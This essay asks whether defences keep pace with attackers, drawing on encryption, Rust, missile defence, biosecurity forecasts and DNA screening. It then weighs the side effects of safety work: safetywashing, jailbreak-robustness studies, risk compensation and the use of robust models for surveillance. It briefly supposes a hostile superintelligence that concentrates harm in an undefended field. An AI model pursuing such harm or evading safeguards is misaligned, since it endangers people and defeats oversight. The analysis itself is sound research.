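Memory safety was slow to reach low-level software. Programmers have used C, which lacks it, since the 1970s. Java offered it in the 1990s but was too slow or too bulky for many of the programs closest to a phone's hardware. Mozilla began sponsoring Rust in 2009 partly to solve this problem. More funding for a language like Rust in the 1990s might have prevented years of memory-safety flaws, although nobody can say whether the effort would have succeeded.

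Google's figures don't show how many fewer phones criminals broke into. Attackers can still use other kinds of flaw or trick the phone's owner. But they can no longer count on a steady supply of new memory-safety flaws, and this gain should last as long as Google keeps writing new code in safer languages.

### Why the missile shield did not work

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative spent about $30 billion over the next decade on lasers, sensors and interceptors, some of them designed to orbit the Earth. It never produced a shield that could stop a large Soviet attack.

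Such a shield had to be nearly perfect. The Soviet Union had roughly 10,000 long-range nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s, so a defence that stopped 90% of them would still have let 1,000 through. The attacker could also respond cheaply by adding decoys. Outside the atmosphere, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so the defender must tell them apart or shoot at both.

Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms-control advisers, set a test for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in 1985. Extra defence had to cost less than the extra missiles or decoys needed to overcome it, and SDI never met that condition. If an interceptor costs $10 million and a convincing decoy costs $1 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up, and a larger budget does not change that ratio.

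Nobody could test a whole missile shield against a real attack, so it would have had to work the first time, whereas cryptographers can attack a cipher for years before anyone relies on it. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1988 that the shield's software might fail catastrophically in its first battle.

The Soviet threat shrank after 1991, mainly because the Cold War ended and both countries agreed to cut their arsenals. Some of Reagan's supporters think SDI helped by pushing the Soviet Union to negotiate, but it also hindered an agreement. At the 1986 Reykjavik summit, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing on very deep cuts, but the talks failed because Reagan would not confine SDI to the laboratory.

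Gorbachev had reason to worry even about a poor shield. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and one builds a shield that can stop 100. If its rival attacks first, 900 warheads get through, so the shield is nearly useless. But if the country with the shield attacks first and destroys 900 of its rival's warheads, the shield can stop all 100 that remain. The rival therefore sees the shield as preparation for an attack and may build more missiles or plan to fire them sooner. This was one reason the United States and the Soviet Union had limited missile defences by treaty in 1972. The United States left the treaty in 2002, and in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as a response to American missile defence.

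Missile defence can work when the attacker's weapons are simpler and a miss does less damage. Israel says that its Iron Dome system intercepts about 90% of the short-range rockets it fires at. The interceptors cost far more than the rockets, but the system uses fewer of them by not firing at rockets that will land in empty fields. A 90% success rate is excellent against conventional rockets because one that gets through may destroy a house. The same rate would be hopeless against 10,000 nuclear warheads because about 1,000 would get through, and each could destroy a city.

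### What the successes have in common

Once somebody has designed a good cipher, such as AES, or a safer programming language, millions of people can use it at almost no extra cost, usually without knowing that they do. By contrast, each interceptor protects a limited area and can be fired only once.

Encryption and memory-safe languages also make the attacker's work much harder, for reasons defenders can explain. Defenders could know that trying 2^128 keys is infeasible without predicting every attack on AES, and a language that checks every use of a list stops attacks nobody has thought of yet. People could test both for years, and neither gives a rival country much reason to fear a first strike.

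Current defences for AI models share only some of these advantages. A company can copy a jailbreak filter to all its servers at once, and outsiders can test it. But no known change to a language model doubles an attacker's work while adding almost none for the defender, as an extra bit in a cipher's key does. Training against known attacks is more like the way people for centuries repaired each cipher after somebody had broken it. Formal verification of ordinary software looks much more like Google's change of programming language, because it rules out a whole type of error in advance. If history is a guide, research that might find similar protections for AI models is worth more than its record so far suggests, and so is work that moves existing software onto foundations that already provide them.

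History is a limited guide, however, because it is easy to choose cases that support either conclusion. People remember the Advanced Encryption Standard and the Strategic Defense Initiative because their results were clear. They less often discuss spam filters or antivirus software, where attackers and defenders have kept adapting for decades and neither has won. Some dangers have also faded without much defensive work, and histories rarely cover defences that turned out to be unnecessary.

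Whether defence caught up also depends on when one judges it and how broadly one defines the technology. Cryptography looked like a failure for defenders in 1998, when DES was broken, and like a lasting success in 2020. Since December 2026 it has looked like a success for AES and an open question for elliptic curves. Defenders have clearly succeeded in reducing Android's memory-safety flaws, but they have had no such clear success in computer security as a whole.

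A fairer test would choose the cases before looking at the results. Researchers could take every type of software flaw in a catalogue from 2005, record how much effort went into preventing each one, and see which were rarer 20 years later. If the types that received the most effort declined no faster than the others, AES and Android would look like lucky exceptions.

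## Forecasts and expert judgement on biological defences

Many people fear AI's effect on biology most, since a single contagious virus could kill millions. The anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001 killed five people, but nobody is known to have deliberately caused a large epidemic, so researchers have no record comparable to their counts of software flaws. The evidence on whether earlier defences would help is therefore mostly expert judgement, plus tests of single components such as the software that screens orders for DNA.

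### Why attackers may have the advantage

A contagious disease spreads by itself, whereas a criminal has to break into each hospital separately. If 100 people catch a new virus and each case infects 2.5 others a week later, there will be about 950,000 new cases in week ten.

Defenders have to notice an outbreak, identify the virus, and then develop, test, make and distribute a vaccine. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine 11 months later, in December. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years. A year after the British decision, more than 40% of the world's people still had not had a dose of any COVID-19 vaccine.

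The same arithmetic can also favour defenders, because measures that slow the spread multiply each other's effects.

| Measures in place from the start | People each case infects | New cases in week ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 950,000 |
| One that halves transmission | 1.25 | 930 |
| Three that cut it by 30%, 25% and 25% | 0.98 | 85 |

An outbreak dies out once each case infects, on average, fewer than one other person. A set of mediocre defences can therefore stop an epidemic if together they bring transmission below that threshold, whereas a shield against nuclear missiles had to be almost perfect. The calculation assumes each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone, which is optimistic if, for instance, people with clean air at work stop wearing masks.

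Attackers also face difficulties. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), some experts think novices would still struggle to get equipment and regulated materials and carry out complex procedures. A contagious virus may also spread back to the attacker's own country, which should deter governments more than people who want to kill indiscriminately.

### Five defences and how long they take

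The times below are rough, and most of them come from experience with COVID-19.

| Defence | What it does | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Makes it harder to buy the material for a dangerous virus | Up to two years to fix one gap in the software |
| Early detection | Gives every other defence more time | Eight months for a national US programme that tests sewage for a known virus |
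| Protective equipment | Keeps essential workers safe at once | Days from a stockpile, months if factories must expand |
| Cleaner indoor air | Slows any disease that spreads through the air | Weeks for portable filters, years to refit most buildings |
| Vaccines | Give people lasting protection | 11 months for COVID-19 |

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut the last figure to 100 days. In the example above, a vaccine that fast would still come too late by itself, because there would be 37 million new cases a week by week 14. If other measures had halved transmission, there would be about 2,300 a week. Faster vaccines would therefore help much more if the world could already slow an outbreak by other means.

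An early start matters most for equipment and indoor air, because stockpiles and ventilation systems help in the first weeks of an outbreak only if they are already in place. Refitting a million classrooms would be slow even with AI's help, and writing the rules is slow too. ASHRAE, the American engineering society that writes ventilation standards, published its standard for controlling infectious aerosols in buildings in July 2023, more than three years after COVID-19 appeared.

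Cleaner air would also prevent ordinary colds and flu, so people have reasons to pay for it that are unrelated to AI. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander mentions one such effort, a new philanthropic project to end respiratory infections. If projects like this would succeed without extra money from people worried about AI, that money would add less.

### Repairing the software that screens DNA orders

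Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence resembles a known hazard. In October 2023, two Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools for designing proteins could help someone evade these checks, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, Microsoft's page on the work. The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* two years later. By then, the researchers and the makers of the screening software had found the gap and deployed updates.

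Before the repair, the software missed thousands of altered sequences. Afterwards, it caught 97% of the most dangerous ones, Donlon reports. The sequences were computer predictions, so nobody knows how many of the proteins would work. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thinks it will be harder to predict the danger of synthetic proteins that do not exist yet.

A small group found a weakness and mostly repaired it within two years, which is encouraging evidence that such weaknesses can be fixed. The bigger problem is getting companies to use the software, because the repair helps only those that do. Harvard's Belfer Center points out that US rules improve screening for federally funded research but do not bind all private suppliers.

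Suppose companies that screen fill 80% of orders. A dangerous order placed at random then has a 78% chance of being caught. Better software that catches 99% would raise this only to 79%, whereas getting every company to use the existing software would raise it to 97%. The difference is larger for an attacker who looks for a company that does not screen. A law requiring every company to screen therefore probably deserves more effort now than further improvements to the software.

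### What experts expected safeguards to achieve

The most direct estimate of how much such measures would help comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to a report carried by WISH Pittsburgh. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had both biosecurity and laboratory experience. But the institute had invited about 1,500 experts and warned them that the survey could take 5 to 15 hours, so the 46 who finished it may be unusually interested in the danger.

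It asked how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how the answer would change if AI gained certain abilities, and if governments and companies took certain precautions.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
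| The same, with AI safeguards and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The last two rows give the fair comparison for the precautions, which lower the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points, or 68%, and remove about nine tenths of the increase that the experts attributed to AI. If the yearly risk stayed the same, introducing the precautions two years sooner would lower the total chance of such an epidemic by about 1.7 percentage points. If each epidemic killed 100,000 people, the minimum that counts, the earlier start would prevent about 1,700 deaths on average, which later precautions could not reverse.

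However, the 0.4% estimate assumes not only better screening but also that the most advanced models have closed weights and protections against jailbreaks. Open-weight models now follow the best closed ones within months, and their users can remove the safeguards. A funder who pays only for DNA screening therefore cannot count on the whole 68%. The estimate also leaves out masks, cleaner air and vaccines, which would still work after an attacker had obtained a virus.

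### How far the experts disagree

A later survey by the same institute shows how widely forecasts can vary around these medians. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028. Thirty were biosecurity experts, 17 were virologists and 30 were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. The question was slightly broader, because it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

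That range matters a great deal for deciding what to fund. Assuming again that each outbreak causes 100,000 deaths, precautions that cut the risk by 68% would save at least 680 lives a year on average if the risk is 1%, but only about three if it is 0.005%.

By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team of virologists, an ability that experts in the first survey had associated with a fivefold increase in risk. Yet experts in the second survey, conducted after that, still put the risk at 0.3%. The two groups were mostly different people with different views, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that experts may react more strongly to an imagined test result than to a real one.

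Parry and colleagues also asked people to predict the result of an experiment in which the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some novices had only internet access, and others could also use AI models. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% for the internet group and 5.2% for the AI group, a difference that could easily be chance.

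After learning this, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%, and the answers moved closer together. The forecasters also saw each other's predictions, so some of that agreement may reflect people moving towards the group.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modelled attacks by individuals and very small groups. The model combines how many people have the skills, how many would try, how many the authorities would stop and how often an attack would become an epidemic. If AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps with planning, the yearly chance of an epidemic in the model rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. The 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%. Eleven reviewers'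 median estimates of the two chances were 0.1% and 0.6%.

These figures resemble the institute's but are not fully independent of them, because Righetti also used data from a forecasting survey that the institute helped run. The disagreement is larger for rarer events. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in a 2022 tournament the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 0.01%, while the median biorisk expert put it at 1%.

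### Whether defence must work in every field

Some critics doubt the whole strategy of speeding up defences. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure favour the attacker, so giving everyone powerful AI will not let defenders keep up. They want governments to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists, much as they guard the material for nuclear weapons.

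Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, doubt that defences can be good enough in every field that matters. Excellent protection against disease does not stop an attacker from causing a catastrophe through computer networks, or through a technology nobody has thought to defend against.

How serious this is depends on the attacker. Suppose four fields each carry an independent 5% chance of catastrophe, for a combined risk of about 18.5%. If defences cut the risk in three of them to 1%, the combined risk falls to about 7.8%, even with the fourth unchanged. This reasonably describes accidents and terrorists who know only one field. But a superintelligence that wanted to harm people could put all its effort into the fourth field, and the work on the other three might achieve very little.

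Supporters reply that the defenders will have AI too. Vitalik Buterin has argued that an AI capable of designing a super-plague would probably appear in a world where medicine and detection had also improved enormously. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a similar hope, that AI that could create a pathogen will also be able to prevent it or inoculate people against it, but warns that anyone can adapt open models in private. Buterin's argument is strongest for defences already in use, because a laboratory that can design a vaccine in a day still needs time to make and distribute it.

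Bengio and colleagues explain that it is hard to help defenders without also helping attackers, because the AI tools that design medicines can also help design toxins. In one study they cite, 23% of the best biological AI tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those, or about one in seven of the best tools, were fully open source. Governments can restrict such tools, which slows medical research, or support them, which may help attackers. Bengio and colleagues don't recommend either option, but they think using AI for detection, vaccines and drugs is probably a key part of the answer because current safeguards are limited.

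Masks, air filters and customer checks largely avoid this dilemma because they would do little to help someone make a weapon. They are also compatible with what Hendrycks and his co-authors want. The precautions that lowered the experts' estimate to 0.4% combined restrictions on AI models with screening by DNA suppliers, so the survey gives no reason to choose one approach over the other. MIRI's objection is still a good reason not to rely on these defences against a hostile superintelligence.

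### How much weight the forecasts can bear

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

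Forecasters have also underestimated how quickly AI would advance in biology. Most people in the institute's first survey expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but it did so within a few months. A forecast on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 10% chance that OpenAI would rate a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as "High" by the end of 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI treated two models as "High" that year, though only as a precaution.

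But forecasters have not similarly underestimated AI's effects in the world. Todd notes that most of them correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. They overestimated how much AI would help in the Active Site experiment, and the virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate. The superforecasters were the most accurate group on that experiment but the least accurate on AI progress, so no group has been reliable on every part of the question.

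Experts also expected too much harm in a 2005 survey that Righetti cites. They put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Insurgents in Iraq added chlorine to bombs in 2007, but there was no mass-casualty attack on the scale people feared.

An estimate of epidemic risk combines all these judgements. If forecasters underestimate AI's abilities and overestimate how much those abilities help attackers, the errors partly cancel, and nobody knows which is larger. Experience will not soon show how high the risk is, either. The chance of a decade without such an epidemic is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%, so ten years without one would be only weak evidence for the lower figure.

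The estimates of what precautions would achieve are even harder to check, because each depends on something that may never happen. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts like these as an open challenge. For now, the 68% reduction is best read as a sign that informed people think precautions would help considerably, but it is too uncertain to use for comparing projects.

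Experiments can improve on it much sooner. Forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated its study in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If the 2026 figure were 25%, with only 5% succeeding without AI, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. Repeating the study with current models would cost little compared with refitting buildings, and it would show whether forecasters are again underestimating AI. Meanwhile, the uncertainty favours defences that are worth having even if the risk is at the low end of the estimates. Cleaner air in schools and hospitals is the best candidate, because it would prevent illness every winter even without an attack.

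## How defensive work can add to harm

Some defensive work, such as cleaning the air in schools, is unlikely to hurt anyone, but other work can have harmful side effects. The net-effect premise is that these don't outweigh the benefit. Published fixes can show attackers where a flaw was, giving only some countries early access to a strong AI model can leave the others less protected, and a missile shield can alarm a rival. Defensive research may also make AI more capable, encourage people to take more risks, protect an oppressive government's systems or weaken support for other policies.

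### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Suppose again that criminals can break into hospitals' records from month 12, and that a project brings the defence forward from month 30 to month 24. If the project's published methods let criminals start in month 8, the exposed period shrinks only from 18 months to 16. If the methods let them start in month 4, the period grows to 20 months, and the project has done harm.

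One respondent to an *Expert Survey* (2025) on AI reliability and security similarly worried that research on predicting which abilities new models will have might also help people build dual-use abilities, which could cancel out the safety benefit.

This kind of spillover is hard to measure directly. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied the related question of whether models that do well on safety tests are simply more capable. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and put them on a common scale. As a capability score, they used the weighted combination of these scores on which the models differed most, which captured about 71% of the variation. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety test. The correlation is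 100% if the two rankings are the same, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and near zero if they are unrelated. For image classifiers, they used accuracy on a standard set of pictures as the capability score.

| Robustness test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs that confuse classifiers | 98% |
| Text questions chosen because they fooled older models | 82% |
| Text with typos, paraphrases and misleading additions | 66% |
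| Three kinds of jailbreak | −28% to −43% |
| Pictures with small, calculated changes to the pixels | −42% |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety tests they examined were closely correlated with models' capability. A company can improve its scores on such tests just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting this as progress on safety. Training a larger model may even increase the danger, because the more capable models also contained much more knowledge that could help someone make weapons or break into computers.

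The more capable models were no more resistant to jailbreaks and were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found no such disadvantage in a mostly newer group of models. The correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance was 8% across 21 models and 34% across a larger group of 41. Among models of similar capability, the company that made the model accounted for more than half of the differences in resistance. This fits AISI's view that strong safeguards come mostly from companies' effort.

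These results suggest that work on jailbreaks is more than relabelled capability research, but they don't show whether it also makes models more capable. To find out, researchers would have to test a model's general and hacking abilities before and after adding a defence. The effect is probably small for a filter that blocks dangerous requests. It could be much larger for a model trained to attack, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red, which would be useful to anyone who stole it.

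### Safer systems and heavier use

Suppose hospitals give an AI assistant a million tasks a year, and it makes a harmful mistake in 2 of every 10,000, or 200 a year. If researchers halve that rate and hospitals respond by giving the assistant three million tasks a year, it will make 300 harmful mistakes a year, although each task is safer. Taking more risk because something has become safer is called risk compensation.

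Whether patients are worse off depends on who did the other two million tasks before. If hospital staff did them and made 3 harmful mistakes per 10,000, the total number of harmful mistakes falls from 800 to 300. The total rises only if the staff made fewer than half as many mistakes per task as the improved assistant, or if nobody did them before.

The essay *Notes on risk compensation* shows how safety work could even make a catastrophe more likely. In its model, other people first do an amount of safety work, S, and an AI lab then chooses how capable a system to deploy, C. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), and the lab's expected benefit is

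(C + k) × e^(−C/S)

where k measures how much better the lab considers life without its AI than a catastrophe. The lab does best by choosing C = S − k, or by deploying nothing if S is smaller than k. The table uses k = 1. Its last column assumes that the lab has nothing to gain from raising C above 3.

| Safety work, S | Lab's choice of C without a limit | Chance of avoiding catastrophe without a limit | Chance if C stops at 3 |
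|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 90% |

Without a limit, more safety work always makes a catastrophe more likely, because the lab responds by deploying a much more capable system. If there is a limit, safety work raises the risk at first and then lowers it. The essay compares this with aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once flying was common, further safety work made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly.

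In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger calls the middle stage, when an AI system mostly does what people want but nobody can fully trust it, the "ditch of danger". A badly behaved system isn't worth deploying, but one at this stage is very profitable. Krueger imagines earning a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. That is about 8,000 deaths on average, and other people bear almost all of the risk.

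Competition can make compensation stronger. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which companies use a safety breakthrough to build riskier systems and outdo their rivals, which can cancel the whole safety benefit. Total risk can even rise, though Modeling Cooperation considers that "highly unlikely" in practice. If companies are already building the most capable systems they can, they can't compensate in this way, and safety work reduces the risk.

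A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* argued that AI companies are in roughly this position, because they already hold back so little that better safety could not make them much less cautious. That has been less true since 2026. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale because of its hacking ability, and the US government lifted its restrictions on Claude Fable 5 once Anthropic had dealt with a jailbreak. So better safeguards can lead to wider use. But nobody appears to have measured whether wider use of any AI system added more harm than its improved safety prevented.

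The closest evidence from an AI setting comes from an experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), where 338 people played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, developing unsafely earned a player more and moved them 1.5 steps forward instead of 1, but it also raised their chance of losing all their earnings if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

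If the players had compensated strongly, those facing a 60% maximum should have taken more risks than those facing 90%, but the researchers found no significant difference. The 10% group, which they added later, chose unsafe development more often, but this difference was not significant after the first round. Players were more likely to develop unsafely when their rival had just done so or when they had fallen behind. These patterns came from exploratory analyses, and the players risked only their own winnings. Still, the experiment suggests that a company's rivals may affect its caution more than a safer technology does.

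Evidence from older technologies is mixed on whether safety measures lead people to take more risks. In a 1975 study, Sam Peltzman concluded that people responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites a similar finding from youth ice hockey, where helmet mandates went along with more aggressive play. The evidence is especially strong for NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, but many studies in other areas have found little or no effect of this kind. The difference makes sense, because a racing driver can win by going slightly faster, while a commuter gains very little. AI companies in a close race are probably more like the racing driver.

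Compensation also takes time, so harm usually falls at first. For most AI safeguards, wider use will most likely cancel part of the benefit. The main exception would be a safeguard just good enough to persuade a company to deploy something it would otherwise have kept private.

Companies may also cut their own safety work when somebody else does it for them. A grant towards a company's safety costs can leave it with more money for making AI more capable. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that giving each competing firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, but whether this makes a catastrophe more or less likely depends on the size of the market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a theoretical model to show that weak rules can also backfire if they bind only the firms that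 adapt an AI system for particular uses. In the same model, suitable standards for both these firms and the system's creator improve safety and performance.

### Whom a robust model protects

Suppose a government requires chatbots to refuse questions about a massacre it carried out. Today a citizen might get an answer by disguising the question. If researchers make refusals harder to get around, the model becomes more robust, but the citizen learns nothing. Critch argues more generally in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* that no field of technical safety research is certain to help humanity regardless of who applies it.

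Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) argue in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* that defensive work on facial recognition can add to harm. They responded to a call from the US military's research agency for AI that is safe and cannot be deceived by asking "safe from whom?" A face-recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a defence against one also works against the other.

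They describe how a contest between a surveillance state and protesters might develop. Protesters cover their faces, and the state adopts software that recognises partly hidden faces. The protesters switch to clothing with patterns that confuse the software, and the state trains its system to ignore the patterns. When the protesters try specially printed glasses, the state stops relying on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. Each improvement in robustness leads to more intrusive surveillance.

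Some attacks also help people hold the owners of AI systems to account. One technique tests whether a particular photograph was in a system's training data, which could help someone sue a company that used their photograph without permission. Another extracts information about how a model works, and it may be the only way to discover that a lender's model takes race into account. A company that blocks these attacks protects private data and trade secrets, but it may also hide its own wrongdoing.

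Albert and colleagues don't conclude that robustness research should stop. They want companies to investigate how customers will use their systems, refuse to harden systems for abusive governments, and add features that record misuse or switch a tool off. They admit that similar voluntary measures have had limited success in stopping abuses of commercial spyware.

The contest they describe is hypothetical, and they do not measure how much robustness has helped any government. It also suggests that fragile software would not protect protesters for long, since the state can switch to another method. Meanwhile, hospital patients would go without a diagnostic system that is hard to fool. It therefore seems better to control who gets a defence than to avoid developing it. A company can do this when it runs the system itself, but not when it publishes a toolkit that anyone can download. In democracies,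 laws that let researchers inspect AI systems could replace some of the useful attacks, but people living under a surveillance state cannot count on such laws.

### Faith in defence and other policies

A government that expects defences to work may see less need to slow AI development, restrict dangerous models or improve its institutions. The Course Correct essay argues that people concerned with catastrophic risks already put too much effort into defensive technology and too little into political institutions that work with allies, investigate dangers and stop attackers. The essay gives no figures for how people divide their effort, so this is one observer's impression. Buterin is a counterexample, since he came to support legal liability and possible limits on computing power while continuing to promote defence.

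By contrast, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that governments neglect resilience because restrictions are politically easier. A president can restrict a few AI companies by decree, but protecting schools, hospitals and power grids requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies.

They are wary of what they call extraordinary interventions. A measure is more extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm occurs, burdens toolmakers instead of attackers, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Like Toner, they expect lasting restrictions on dangerous capabilities to become more and more invasive. A government might end up controlling which models and research people may publish, and it might want similar powers over the next powerful technology. The US government once restricted the export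 of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. It later lifted most of these controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that freely available automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale people cannot match, and that defenders have used them to make software safer. But they accept that poorly defended organisations are now in real danger, and that limits on access may help in the short run.

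Their argument is strongest for hacking, where society can usually recover from an attack and learn from it. It is weaker for an engineered pandemic or a hostile superintelligence, because a government that waits for proof of harm may be unable to correct its mistake. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society unprotected.

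Others think defence works best together with restraint. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that much safety research tests whether a model is dangerous, which achieves little if nobody can stop or delay a model that fails. Racing also leaves less time for research. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models for safety work before the next one replaces it.

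*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a pause in making AI more capable. The pause stops the danger of moving to a new level of capability, while the danger of running existing systems continues but falls as safety research progresses. In one of the paper's examples, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level by about 64%. If the later steps would otherwise carry a 20% chance of disaster, this cut would lower the chance to about 8%. The 64% depends on the model's assumptions, and a pause would achieve much less if researchers made little progress.

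Restrictions and defences need not compete, and Kapoor and Narayanan want defenders to use any time that restrictions gain. The danger is that a government will drop a restriction now because it has been promised defences later.

### A test for one project

A funder could ask five questions before supporting a project.

1. Who else could use the results? Estimate how many months the project would bring forward both the defence and the attack. If attackers gain as much time as defenders, the exposed period gets no shorter.
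2. Would more capable models bring the same improvement anyway? Check this on at least 20 models, because Wang and colleagues saw a strong correlation between two safety tests among seven models disappear among 18. Check, too, that a system can't score well by always raising the alarm. On one test they examined, always answering "unsafe" beat five of 21 real models.
3. What will people do once the system is safer? Halving the failure rate reduces the system's total failures only if use less than doubles. If use will grow more than that, find out whether the system replaces something more dangerous.
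4. Whom will the defence stop? Name the first users and the people who might have good reasons to get around it.
5. Could the project become an excuse to drop another protection? If so, make the funding conditional on keeping that protection until the defence works.

Automatic software updates for clinics do well on all five questions. They give attackers little they don't already have, and the clinics already use the software. A public toolkit that makes face recognition harder to fool does badly on the fourth question, because its developers cannot stop a surveillance state from using it. An AI model that finds software flaws is harder to judge. It is worth funding if vendors get it early enough for hospitals to install the fixes before criminals get the model too.
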